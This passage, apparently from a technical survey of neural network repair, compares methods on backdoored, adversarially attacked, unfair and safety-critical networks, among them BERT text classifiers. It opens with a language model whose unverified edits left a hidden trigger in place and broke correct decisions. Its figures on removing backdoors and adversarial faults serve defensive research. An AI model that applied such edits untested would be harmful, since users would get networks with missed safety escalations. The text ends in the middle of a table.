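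The results for the 16 repairs leave out edits that the language model made after a wrong diagnosis. In one network with a hidden trigger, the model changed a single parameter, which left the trigger in place and broke 1,181 correct decisions. In a healthy network, it changed two parameters and broke 2,018 correct decisions. In both cases, the researchers had forced the model to answer after it ran out of time. A user who applied every suggested edit without testing it would have introduced both sets of errors.

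A count of broken decisions also combines two very different kinds of error. The language model's successful repairs caused only unnecessary escalations, which take up some of a physicist's time. All 1,181 broken decisions in the trigger network were missed escalations, where an impossible plan goes ahead without review.

Several successful repairs also failed when the researchers ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes networks faster. Tests in the original arithmetic had shown no damage. The language model had written some weights of 100,000 or more, and the usual 16-bit format cannot hold numbers above 65,504. In most of these networks, the score became undefined for every request. The networks escalate a request only if its score is positive, so they sent every request to automated planning, and accuracy fell to 24.8%.

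### A rule about pairs of people

Individual fairness requires a network to give the same decision to people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender, race or age. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool from the team behind ProRepair. For each person in the repair set, ProF guarantees the same decision for every combination of protected attributes. Individual fairness does not determine which decision is right, so a network that rejects everyone also satisfies it.

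ProF first uses gradient descent on the early layers to bring the features of similar people closer together. The training error includes the error on a small set of ordinary training data, which helps preserve accuracy. A second step then finds the smallest change to the final layer that puts the scores of all similar people on the same side of zero. This step is a linear program with one yes-or-no variable per person, which selects the side.

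A small network from the paper shows why the second step needs accurate bounds:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

A score of zero or more gives one decision and a negative score gives the other. Suppose x₁ is the protected attribute and ranges from 0 to 8, while x₂ ranges from −1 to 1 among people who count as similar. The score is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so the network is unfair because it gives two similar people different decisions.

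Each hidden unit can reach 14, but their sum never exceeds 16. A method that bounds the units separately has to allow for a sum of 28. The smallest change to the final weights that keeps every score at zero or above then has these sizes:

| Bound used | Largest possible h₁ + h₂ | Total weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each unit | 28 | 0.129 |
| ProF's bounds | 19.6 | 0.098 |
| Exact values | 16 | 0.075 |

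In the experiments, a version of ProF with separate bounds also made larger changes and gave lower accuracy.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks that predict income (Adult), reoffending (Compas), credit risk (German Credit) and whether bank customers will accept an offer (Bank). The repair set held 100 random people, most of whom the network already treated fairly. An input counts as unfair if some similar person would get a different decision. The table gives averages in percent over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. GRFT and CARE are earlier fairness repair methods, and "flipping" means fine-tuning on copies of the data with changed protected attributes.

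| | Before | ProF | GRFT | CARE | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair inputs in the repair set | 9.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Unfair inputs in the full dataset | 10.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Unfair inputs among 100,000 random ones | 4.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Test accuracy | 79.1 | 76.9 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

The paper reports 95.93% generalization for ProF on the full dataset, meaning that the share of unfair inputs fell by 95.93% in relative terms, or 10.1 percentage points. The full dataset includes the repair set, but this makes little difference. Even in German Credit, which has 1,000 people, the repair set for gender contained only three of the 26 unfair cases.

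These figures also limit how many inputs the repair can have broken. The remaining unfair cases include anyone whom only the repaired network treats unfairly, so on average ProF introduced unfair treatment for at most 0.4% of the people in the full datasets. Flipping did worse in some cases, such as German Credit, where it raised the share of unfair inputs for gender from 2.6% to 4.3%.

Some ProF repairs looked worse under searches designed to find unfair cases. On average, four search tools found 5% to 16% as many unfair cases after the repair as before, but for race in the Adult data, one of them still found 74% as many.

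ProF's average accuracy loss of 2.3 points is a net figure, and the paper does not report how many individual decisions changed. This matters most for German Credit, where ProF removed all detected unfairness for both gender and age. Accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67% (209 of the 300 people in the test set). About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would score about the same and would also be perfectly fair by this rule. The paper does not report what share of applicants the repaired networks approve, which would show whether this happened. On Adult and Compas, the repaired networks score well above what a constant answer would, so their fairness gains must have another explanation.

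## What shifts the balance between damage and generalization

Repair methods differ in so many ways that comparing two of them rarely shows why their results differ. Experiments that change only one setting of a method are more informative.

### Which layer the repair changes

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. On SqueezeNet, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that PRDNN did far more damage when repairing some layers, mostly early ones, than others. Repair speed was a poor guide to choosing a layer, since with 100 photographs the layer that took the least time to repair also had the highest drawdown.

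On digits, the earlier of the two layers they tried did less damage. The table gives drawdown and then generalization, in points.

| Lines repaired | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 |

The last layer has only 1,010 weights and biases, while layer 2 has 10,100. With 100 lines, the linear program has about 144,000 inequalities, so the smaller layer may have to change a lot to satisfy them all. On the aircraft network HCAS, PRDNN also did more damage when it repaired the last layer than when it repaired the first hidden layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend later layers only for ImageNet networks.

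Ma and colleagues argue for changing early layers. In their view, the last layers divide the feature space into one zone per class, and moving a zone affects every image. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of a backdoored network's features. After repair with APRNN, the clusters for different classes had merged and accuracy had fallen by nearly 40 points. ProRepair kept the clusters separate, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

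These findings conflict less than they seem to. ProRepair leaves only the end of the network unchanged. This part contains one activation layer in small networks and two in large ones. ProRepair's "early layers" are all the others, so they would include many of the layers that count as late in SqueezeNet.

The two methods also choose their changes differently. PRDNN minimizes the weight change, and if the change is in an early layer, all the later layers transform its effect on other images. ProRepair aims for a safe box of feature values for each listed image. It finds the box by starting at the image's current features and shifting until the verifier confirms that the last layers give the right answer everywhere inside. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to reduce

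average over listed images of ‖f(x) − h‖

where f(x) stands for the image's features and h for the center of its box. It stops once the network classifies every listed image correctly. The last layers stay the same, so a clean image becomes misclassified only if its own features move into another class's zone.

Ma and colleagues measure the distance to the center of the box because the distance to the box shrinks to zero at its edge, and training could stall just outside. Generalization improved as they increased the box's radius from a small value, then declined slightly at very large radii, such as 2.0. They suggest that a small box can get stuck before it reaches a safe area, and that the verifier's bounds become too loose for a large one.

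No experiment has directly tested why ProRepair does so little damage. Accuracy stayed high even when single target points replaced the boxes, so the boxes can't be the main reason. The reason is more likely something both versions share, such as leaving the last layers unchanged or using gradient descent.

### How many inputs the repair has to fix

Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair digit-recognition networks with different activation functions, using 1 to 100 foggy digits. Hardswish outputs zero for sums below −3, leaves sums above 3 unchanged, and follows a curve in between. GELU, which most transformers use, is curved throughout. The table gives drawdown, then generalization, in points.

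| Images repaired | Hardswish | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 / 5.54 | 0.05 / 1.38 | not reported |
| 10 | 9.15 / 13.08 | 13.24 / 6.49 | not reported |
| 50 | 25.61 / 17.53 | 32.60 / 8.66 | not reported |
| 100 | 25.28 / 25.44 | 42.21 / 13.80 | 1.28 / 31.53 |

After repair with 100 images, the GELU network lost about 4,200 correct answers on the 10,000 clean digits and gained about 1,240 on the 9,000 foggy ones. The ReLU network had the same shape and APRNN changed the same layer, but its drawdown was only 1.28 points. The comparison is inexact because the ReLU repair set included a few images that the network already classified correctly, and the paper does not give the other two networks' original accuracies.

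Much of the difference probably arises because APRNN's linear program requires each unit it models to be on a straight piece of the activation function for every listed image. This is always true in a ReLU network. In a Hardswish network, a unit whose sum is 0 first has to move to −3 or 3, which disturbs the outputs for other images without correcting anything. Each extra listed image may require more of these moves. Tao and colleagues do not test this explanation and leave high drawdown in these networks to future work.

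Curved activation functions are less of a problem for ProRepair, which uses gradient descent and doesn't need them to be piecewise linear. When Ma and colleagues used it to repair backdoored GELU networks, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on traffic signs and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on new triggered images rose by 84 and 61 points, respectively. With tanh, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.9 points. These figures are not directly comparable with APRNN's because the networks and the fault were different.

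Ma and colleagues also varied the number of triggered images from 10 to 100. ProRepair's accuracy stayed stable, and it generalized best throughout. PRDNN and APRNN generalized better with more images, but their accuracy was erratic, and some of the larger repairs ran out of memory or had no solution. The researchers also gave SEAM and I-REPAIR, the two methods without guarantees, more clean data, up to 5% of the training set. This generally helped SEAM, but I-REPAIR still could not remove the blended trigger.

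A larger repair set can also reduce damage. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned their digit network at the lower learning rate, drawdown was smaller with 100 lines than with 10. The extra lines also added clean digits that the network had to keep classifying correctly, whereas APRNN's repair sets for the Hardswish and GELU networks contained only misclassified inputs.

### How many inputs the repair has to keep

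A repair can also include a separate *preservation set* of inputs whose answers must not change. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for two text classifiers, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, on two tasks. SST-2 tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is positive or negative, and RTE tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. The faults are sentences altered to fool language models.

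WARP changes only the layer before the last one, which has 768 × 768 weights. Let an input's *gap* be the score of its required label minus the highest other score, so that a positive gap means the network gives the required answer. WARP finds the weight change β by solving a quadratic program:

minimize (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ

subject to

gapᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 for every input to fix

gapⱼ + cⱼ·β ≥ 0.3 for every input to keep

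ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors aᵢ and cⱼ give the rate at which each gap changes with β, and ρ and λ are constants. The variable ξᵢ allows the program to fall short on an input to fix, with a penalty, but no shortfall is allowed on the inputs to keep.

The formulas for the gaps are first-order approximations, which assume that each unit's output keeps changing at its current rate. For example, if a ReLU unit has a sum of 0.2 and the repair lowers it by 0.5, the approximation gives an output of −0.3, but the true output is 0. PRDNN avoids this error by keeping a second copy of the network. WARP instead alternates between solving the program and recalculating the rates until every input to fix has a true gap of at least 1, which took four to six rounds.

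The final check uses the real network, so the guarantee for the inputs to fix is exact. The guarantee for the inputs to keep is only approximate. Of the 800 kept inputs, 2 had gaps slightly below 0.3 after the first SST-2 repair and 14 did after the second, although the network still classified them all correctly.

WARP also calculates a *certified radius* around each repaired input:

radius = gap / (2 × ‖W‖ × ‖W_c‖)

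W and W_c are the weights of the repaired layer and the last layer, and the bars stand for the most each can stretch a vector. No change shorter than this radius can alter the label. (The paper's bound on how fast the gap can change is too low by a factor of up to √2, but the 2 in the formula more than offsets this.) The radius applies to the 768 features that enter the repaired layer, so a user can't tell from it which rewordings of a sentence are safe.

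The radius is also very conservative. In tests with random changes to the features, the label typically first changed at about 25 times the radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. In DistilBERT, at most five of the 1,207 altered SST-2 test sentences lay within 20 radii of a repaired input. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, from 88% at 20 to 25 radii to 47% beyond 50 radii.

Hsu and colleagues measured damage only on inputs that the network classified correctly just before the program ran, so every error afterwards is a broken input. They first varied the number of inputs to fix, with 800 inputs to keep for SST-2 and 200 for RTE. The table gives the percentage of ordinary inputs broken and then the generalization in points, calculated from the published accuracies.

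| Inputs to fix | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT | RTE, DistilBERT | RTE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / 12.3 | 3.8 / 6.7 | 5.8 / −1.3 | 2.2 / −4.6 |
| 25 | 3.8 / 30.1 | 4.8 / 19.5 | 13.0 / 1.5 | 9.4 / 3.1 |
| 50 (47 for RTE, DistilBERT) | 6.8 / 39.6 | 6.2 / 38.1 | 16.2 / 6.4 | 13.8 / 5.1 |
| 75 | 7.5 / 44.7 | 7.0 / 40.0 | – | – |
| 108 (105 for BERT) | 8.6 / 48.1 | 7.3 / 42.2 | – | – |

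On SST-2, most of the gain came from the first 50 inputs. On RTE, the largest repairs broke about one ordinary input in seven and gained only five or six points. Those gains are uncertain because the RTE test has only 222 altered inputs, which gives each accuracy a 95% margin of error of more than six points.

The researchers then varied the number of inputs to keep and used the full set of inputs to fix:

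| Inputs to keep | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, BERT | RTE, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 53.9 | 85.0 / 18.8 |
| 50 | 47.1 / 56.0 | 49.3 / 50.6 | 38.2 / 3.6 |
| 200 | 20.2 / 51.1 | 19.3 / 48.2 | 16.2 / 6.4 |
| 400 | 13.5 / 49.4 | 11.0 / 46.5 | – |
| 800 | 8.6 / 48.1 | 7.3 / 42.2 | – |
| 2,400 | 4.2 / 43.4 | 4.5 / 38.3 | – |

When the repair program didn't require any answers to stay the same, the repaired SST-2 networks got about 99% of ordinary inputs wrong. Random guessing between two labels would get half of them right, so the repair must have reversed nearly every answer. Every input the program had to fix needed the opposite label.

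This reversal also explains why useless networks got the best generalization scores in the experiment. Before the repair, DistilBERT classified 20.9% of the altered SST-2 sentences correctly, so reversing every answer would give an accuracy of 79.1%, close to the measured 79.5%.

Adding inputs to keep removes most of this damage with a modest loss of generalization. In DistilBERT, increasing their number from 200 to 2,400 reduced the share of broken inputs from 20.2% to 4.2% and lowered generalization by 7.7 points. However, the inputs to keep came from the same source as the test inputs (Yelp reviews for SST-2 and the RTE training data for RTE), so the experiment does not show whether the protection extends to other kinds of text.

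The figures also leave out any damage from a preparatory step, in which WARP briefly fine-tunes the last two layers on eight examples to make the scores more responsive to weight changes. The researchers chose the test inputs after this step.

Hsu and colleagues compared WARP with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. All three methods used the same inputs to fix and the same inputs to keep. WARP had the highest accuracy on altered sentences in all four combinations of task and network. But LoRA kept more accuracy than WARP on ordinary inputs in all four, and full fine-tuning did so in three. WARP and full fine-tuning corrected all the inputs to fix, whereas LoRA corrected only 46% to 92% of them.

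The researchers suggest that the quadratic program accounts for WARP's advantage over LoRA, because both methods have 3,072 adjustable numbers. But by their own definitions, WARP has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 in each round. WARP limits the weight change to two main directions of the weight matrix, and the number of directions is called the *rank*. Raising the rank to 32 made little difference to DistilBERT on SST-2 but increased the repair time from 33 seconds to 16 minutes. The paper concludes that BERT does best at rank 2 on both tasks, but BERT's RTE results were better at rank 8 on both measures.

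### How many dimensions the region has

APRNN's results for region repair differ between two papers. Tao and colleagues repaired the 3×100 digit network on boxes around foggy digits in which 5 to 16 pixels could each vary by 0.1. The worst drawdown was under 0.5 points. Ma and colleagues tested APRNN on a network of the same shape from the same source, with the same pixel range. The largest accuracy loss was 1.28 points for boxes with fewer than ten dimensions, but 20.13 points for boxes with 16.

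Ma and colleagues used misclassified digits from the ordinary training set, while the other team used foggy digits. The misclassified digits may be harder to separate from other clean digits than the foggy ones are. Both teams varied the first non-zero pixels of an image. In an ordinary digit, these are at the top of the pen stroke. In a foggy digit, they are probably in a corner, because fog also lightens the background. Clean digits are black there, so changing the first-layer weights for those pixels does not affect how the network classifies clean digits.

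This can't be the whole explanation, because Tao and colleagues also varied randomly chosen pixels and report that the choice made little difference. Also, 20.13 is the worst result from 20 repairs, two of which failed, so the typical loss was presumably smaller.

In both tests, each added dimension doubles the number of corners that must share one activation pattern. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, APRNN's losses reached 8 to 9 points with only eight or nine dimensions, even though each value could vary by just 2/255.

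ProRepair's accuracy hardly depended on the number of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, it averaged between 76.25% and 76.28% after repairs with 20 to 160 varying values. How many of the repairs succeeded depended heavily on how tight the verifier's bounds were. Ma and colleagues tried three verifiers, with 50 repairs at each size:

| Varying values | IBP (loosest bounds) | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA (tightest) |
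|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

### Fine-tuning first, then a solver

PRoViT, Nawas and colleagues' method for vision transformers, can run one round of last-layer fine-tuning before its linear program. The table gives drawdown, then generalization, in points for the transformer DeiT, with the same kind of repair set as in their ViT-L/32 test.

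| Classes repaired | Linear program | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.01 / 44.8 | 0.28 / 54.3 | −0.01 / 50.0 |
| 8 | −0.01 / 32.9 | 0.80 / 39.3 | 0.06 / 38.1 |
| 12 | 0.00 / 34.8 | 1.43 / 41.7 | 0.14 / 40.4 |
| 16 | 0.05 / 32.0 | 2.40 / 37.4 | 0.40 / 38.0 |
| 20 | 0.05 / 31.5 | 4.33 / 35.8 | 0.62 / 37.5 |

With 16 or 20 classes, the combination generalized slightly better than fine-tuning alone and had about a sixth of its drawdown. Fine-tuning alone continues until the network classifies every listed image correctly, and those extra rounds apparently caused most of the damage and added little generalization.

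Restricting the linear program to the weights for the repaired classes also makes it much faster. On another transformer, ViT-B/16, the restricted program repaired 700 images in 261 seconds, while a program that could change the weights for all 1,000 classes took nearly eight hours. The two repairs had similar drawdown and generalization.

The combination failed on convolutional networks. With four classes, its drawdown was 77.9 points on ResNet152, the same as for fine-tuning alone, and 46.0 points on VGG19. The linear program alone did far less damage to both. One round of fine-tuning must have done most of this damage. The linear program then minimized the change to the damaged weights, with no constraints that would have restored the original behavior on clean images.

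Hsu and colleagues write that this combination does not work for text classifiers because the solver destroys the generalization gained from fine-tuning, but they publish no results to support this. On DeiT, adding the solver reduced generalization by at most about four points compared with full fine-tuning, and the combination always generalized better than the linear program alone. The claim could still be true for text, since the last layer of their two-label classifiers has only 2 × 768 weights, which leaves a solver little room to correct errors without undoing other changes.

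## Broad comparisons of retraining and search-based repair

Most papers on repair test one new method against a few others. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 existing methods on the same five image classifiers.

The study collected 36 published methods and kept the 16 that could be reproduced and adapted. Six of these retrain the whole network. Two, REASSURE and 3M-DNN, repair particular layers. The other eight change only a few suspicious weights or units, mostly by trial-and-error search. PRDNN and APRNN were among the methods left out, so the study does not compare them with retraining.

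### Sixteen methods on five networks

You et al. tested networks ranging from an 8-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer ImageNet classifier. Their accuracies before repair were between 65.5% and 97.9%. For methods that needed extra data, the researchers used a separate repair set. They ran each method three times, chose the best version of each repaired network on validation images, and measured it on test images.

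Their repair rate is the share of test-set errors that a repair corrects, so it measures generalization. The printed formula divides by all test inputs, but the published rate of over 70% on MNIST is possible only as a share of the errors. The negative flip rate is a share of all test inputs.

| Average | Retraining | Layer repair | Neuron repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen errors corrected | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
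| Test inputs broken | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Methods that worked on all five networks | 3 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |

These averages make retraining look better than it is because they exclude five corrupted runs, all from retraining methods. You et al. labeled a run "corrupted" if accuracy fell by more than 10%, and they published no other results for those runs. Even if each broke only enough inputs to lower accuracy by a tenth, including them would raise the average share of broken inputs from 1.9% to about 2.9%.

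Some methods corrected errors but introduced others. On CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 with some images in gray, Editable Training (the method of Sinitsin and colleagues) corrected 36.5% of the errors, or about 1,260 images, but introduced errors on about 1,240 others, 12.4% of the 10,000 test images. GenMuNN, which mutates weights at random, neither corrected nor introduced any errors on four of the networks. Only 11 of 63 runs corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used retraining.

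Repair worked worst on the larger networks. Apricot trains 20 extra networks on parts of the training data and moves the original network's weights towards those of the extra networks that get a failing input right. It corrected over 70% of unseen errors on MNIST but only 2.6% on CIFAR10S, and it corrupted the ImageNet network. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models, but the datasets differed as well as the network sizes. The study also had no control that simply trained each network for longer, so some of the gain on MNIST may come from extra training unrelated to the listed failures.

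REASSURE introduced errors on seven of the 5,000 MNIST test images (0.14%), although earlier tests on digits found no drawdown. This version needed at least three consecutive fully connected layers, so it probably attached the patch after an intermediate layer, where the locality guarantee doesn't cover input images.

The repairs also had side effects that accuracy does not capture. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, made every network easier to fool with adversarial changes. 3M-DNN worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on face images. You et al. reduced such effects by combining the outputs of the original and repaired networks, for example by averaging their scores. This requires running both networks, and the original network's output can override a correct output from the repaired one.

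### How retraining limits damage

The simplest protection against drawdown is to retrain on old training data along with the failing inputs, so that forgetting an old answer raises the training error. This kept drawdown at or below zero in Fu and Li's tests on digits.

Another protection is to penalize changes to important weights. Tanno and colleagues do this when they remove the influence of a set C of harmful training examples:

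minimize log p(C | θ) + (N/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

The first term lowers the probability that the network gives to the labels of those examples. In the second, θ̂ᵢ is the original value of weight *i*, N is the number of training examples, and Fᵢ (the *Fisher information*) estimates how strongly the network's predictions on the training data depend on that weight. Moving a weight a given distance from its original value adds a hundred times as much to this term if its Fᵢ is a hundred times larger.

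PRDNN's norm treats all weights alike, so its size depends on how the network represents its function. The Fisher penalty largely avoids this problem. If we make a weight ten times larger and compensate elsewhere, the squared distance grows a hundredfold and Fᵢ shrinks by the same factor, so their product stays the same. But computing Fᵢ requires the training data or a stored summary of it.

Early stopping halts training when results on held-out data get worse. Those data must include clean images to reveal damage to ordinary behavior, because held-out failures show only whether the repair still generalizes. On SqueezeNet, early stopping prevented damage but left most of the faults in place.

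A user can also turn a few failures into many similar training images. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, start with 1,000 misclassified photographs that share a corruption, such as fog, and sort them into five clusters. They then use *style transfer*, which gives one image the colors and texture of another while keeping its content, to make clean training images look like the failures. The network trains on each clean image and on two altered copies:

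loss = error on the clean image + λ × disagreement among the three predictions

The clean images protect ordinary behavior, and the second term teaches the network to ignore the corruption.

Yu and colleagues tested three repaired CIFAR-10 networks on thousands of other failures with the same corruption. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption, DeepRepair corrected 55% of these failures on AllConvNet and 64% on DenseNet. AugMix, which mixes general alterations such as rotation, corrected 39% and 57%. Accuracy on clean photographs did not fall for any of the three networks.

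On WideResNet, the strongest network, DeepRepair had no advantage over AugMix. Both methods corrected 69% on average over 13 kinds of corruption, and AugMix did slightly better on the other two kinds. General augmentation can therefore do as well as copying the style of the failures, at least on some networks.

The test may slightly favor AugMix, which trained on the 1,000 failures themselves, whereas DeepRepair used only their style. Each test photograph appears at five levels of severity, so a photograph could be in the repair set at one level and in the test set at another.

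DeepRepair generalized much less in a study by You and colleagues, where the errors were ordinary misclassifications without a common corruption. It corrected 22.5% of unseen errors on digits and 7.2% on faces.

### Scoring a candidate by inputs fixed and broken

Search-based repair changes a few weights and keeps the changes that score best. Arachne, by Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, proceeds as follows:

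1. Rank the weights in the last layer by how strongly the error on the failing inputs depends on them, and keep the top 20 for each failing input.
2. From these, select the weights that offer the best trade-offs between that dependence and the size of the signal they carry. This typically leaves about five weights.
3. Start 100 candidate settings for these weights. In each round, move every candidate towards the best setting it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found.
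4. Stop after 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without improvement.

The score is the sum described earlier, with one term for corrected failing inputs and another for correct inputs left intact. With a single failing input, Arachne succeeded in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the dataset. When the researchers chose the weights at random, it never succeeded.

Repairing the most common confusion on CIFAR-10, cats labeled as dogs, removed 27.5% of those errors on training images and 21.3% on test images. The new errors were mostly on dogs, which the repaired network labeled as cats more often.

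Sohn and colleagues gave retraining the same five failures and 200 correct inputs as Arachne. They counted a run as a success if it corrected at least one failure and broke none of the 200 inputs, so a run that corrected all five failures but broke one input did not count. For another common CIFAR-10 confusion, retraining corrected 75% of the failures and Arachne 44%, but the success rate was 20% for retraining and 80% for Arachne. Overall accuracy was higher after retraining than after Arachne in every case, though the researchers had deliberately undertrained these networks, which made such gains easier.

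Arachne's score depends on the numbers of failing and correct inputs in the search. Suppose there are 2,000 failing inputs and 200 correct ones, and a candidate corrects 100 failures but breaks 50 correct inputs. If the loss is the same on both sets and doesn't change, the candidate's score improves, because 100 is more than 50. NeuRecover, by Tokui and colleagues, uses shares instead:

fitness = (share patched + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + α × (share intact + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

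The same candidate now gains 5 percentage points in the first share and loses 25 in the second. The constant α sets the weight of the second term. NeuRecover also checks the correctly classified inputs with the largest errors instead of a random sample, because these are closest to being misclassified.

In one test, Tokui and colleagues changed only the scoring formula. They repaired a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 1,912 of 10,000 test images. Repair with Arachne's formula corrected about 718 of these errors but introduced about 1,514 new ones. Repair with NeuRecover's formula introduced far fewer errors, about 330, but corrected only about 320, so accuracy still didn't improve.

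Retraining on the original training data plus inputs from the repair set corrected about 692 images and broke 409, a net gain of 283. It raised accuracy more than NeuRecover did in all nine tabulated combinations of network and dataset, although NeuRecover broke a smaller share of correct inputs in six. Retraining here started again from the initial weights, and this restart may itself have broken many of the inputs that retraining broke. Continuing from the trained weights might have broken fewer.

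NeuRecover did better when fixing one particular confusion, such as shirts labeled as T-shirts. The table gives averages over six combinations of network and dataset, with α set to 5 for NeuRecover.

| Method | Targeted errors corrected | Correct inputs broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 5.9% | 0.9% | −0.04 |
| Arachne | 36.5% | 8.9% | −3.6 |
| Retraining | 18.3% | 5.7% | +0.1 |

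NeuRecover broke about a sixth as many inputs as retraining did, but corrected only about a third as many of the targeted errors. NeuRecover would suit a user who has to investigate every new failure by hand. Retraining is the better choice for someone who cares only about overall accuracy.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, choose the weights differently. A unit's *Shapley value* is its average contribution to the output when we add it to every possible combination of the other units. Calculating this exactly would take far too long, so their tool, SHARPEN, approximates it in one backward pass through the network. It compares the values S in a faulty network with those in a clean one and gives each layer the score

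(1/M) Σ |S_faulty − S_clean|

where M is the number of units in the layer. SHARPEN then selects the units with the largest differences in the highest-scoring layers. Its search keeps track of which weight changes work well together, while Arachne's does not.

Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on backdoors, adversarial attacks and unfairness. They report accuracy losses typically below 2%, and improvements over the best earlier methods of up to 10.56%, 5.78% and 11.82%, respectively. They measured those improvements with a score that combines repair and accuracy, so the figures don't show how much damage SHARPEN avoided. For backdoors, SHARPEN needs a clean network, which is a serious limitation because someone who already has one for the same task could often use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

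### Predicting which inputs a repair will break

Repairing a large network can take days. I-REPAIR needed more than 144 hours on the ImageNet network in You and colleagues' study. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023) therefore try to predict, before running a repair, whether it will succeed and what it will damage. In a later study, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues predict which inputs a repair will fix and which it will break.

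Predicting which inputs a repair will break is plausible because a small shift in the outputs changes the label only when the top two scores are close. But broken inputs are usually rare, which makes them hard to identify individually. Suppose a repair will break 100 of 10,000 correct inputs, and a predictor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 80 inputs that will break and 495 that won't, so only about one warning in seven is right. Such a predictor could still help a user choose between repairs or decide which inputs to check first, but it couldn't replace testing the repaired network.

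### Retraining against aircraft safety properties

On the ACAS Xu networks, retraining has to enforce a rule over a whole region, and there is no public training data to replay. *SpecRepair* (2021) adds a penalty for every known counterexample to the ordinary training loss:

new loss = loss on the data + Σ μᵢ × violation at counterexample *i*

Each counterexample's weight, μᵢ, starts at 1. After each round of training, the method doubles the weight of any counterexample that still breaks the rule, and it repeats this until none of them do. After ten doublings, a counterexample weighs 1,024 times as much as it did at the start, and may outweigh the data that preserve the network's behavior on other inputs. Once training ends, a verifier has to search for further counterexamples.

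Boetius and colleagues used this kind of retraining on 34 networks that violate property 2. They replaced the missing training data with random inputs and used the original network's scores as the required outputs. They stopped when the error on a separate random sample began to rise, or after 500 steps.

The study measured damage by comparing each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million grid points, excluding the counterexamples. The weakness of this comparison is that it would count correcting another fault as damage. The papers on PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair include no such comparison.

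ART trains networks to satisfy safety rules by construction. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that ART made all 45 ACAS Xu networks safe, but average accuracy was only 94.4% on the 36 that had been unsafe and 94.3% on the nine that were already safe. Since ART lost almost 6 points even on networks that needed no repair, most of the loss probably came from the training procedure and not from enforcing the rules.

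The same paper's own method, SC-Net, keeps the original network and corrects its output only when that output breaks a rule. It made all 45 networks safe with 100% accuracy, which presumably means agreement with the original networks, since a perfect score against independent labels would be surprising. This approach should avoid the damage from changing shared weights, but it adds some computation to every run.

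You et al. list two more methods of this kind but did not run them or SpecRepair. Veritex uses reachability analysis (calculating which outputs a network can produce from a region of inputs), and BIRDNN imitates the network's correct behavior.

ART's loss of almost 6 points also can't be compared with PRDNN's drawdown of zero on N₂,₉, because the PRDNN result covered only selected points and one property. The closest direct comparison with layer-LP repair is Ma and colleagues' test of ProRepair and APRNN on property 2, but ProRepair is not ordinary retraining and the test did not measure accuracy.

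### Did both sides get the same data and tuning?

Retraining often uses thousands of clean images, while PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE often use only the failures. Some of retraining's low drawdown may therefore come from the extra data rather than the method.

Methods that solve constraints can also use clean data. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) adds correctly classified inputs as constraints, and its solver looks for small weight changes that correct the failures while preserving those answers. It repairs the network separately for each class and then combines the results. This raised accuracy by up to 45.56 points on poisoned images and 10.40 points on adversarial ones. In WARP's experiments on text, adding 800 inputs to preserve as constraints reduced the share of broken inputs from about 99% to under 9%.

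The extra constraints need not add much computation. Requiring the network to keep its answers on 1,000 more clean digits would add 9,000 inequalities to the roughly 144,000 in PRDNN's repair of 100 lines of digits. If the larger program had no solution, the user would learn that changing the chosen layer cannot both make the repair and preserve those answers.

The comparisons differ in how evenly they treated the two sides:

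| Comparison | Retraining received | Other methods received |
|---|---|---|
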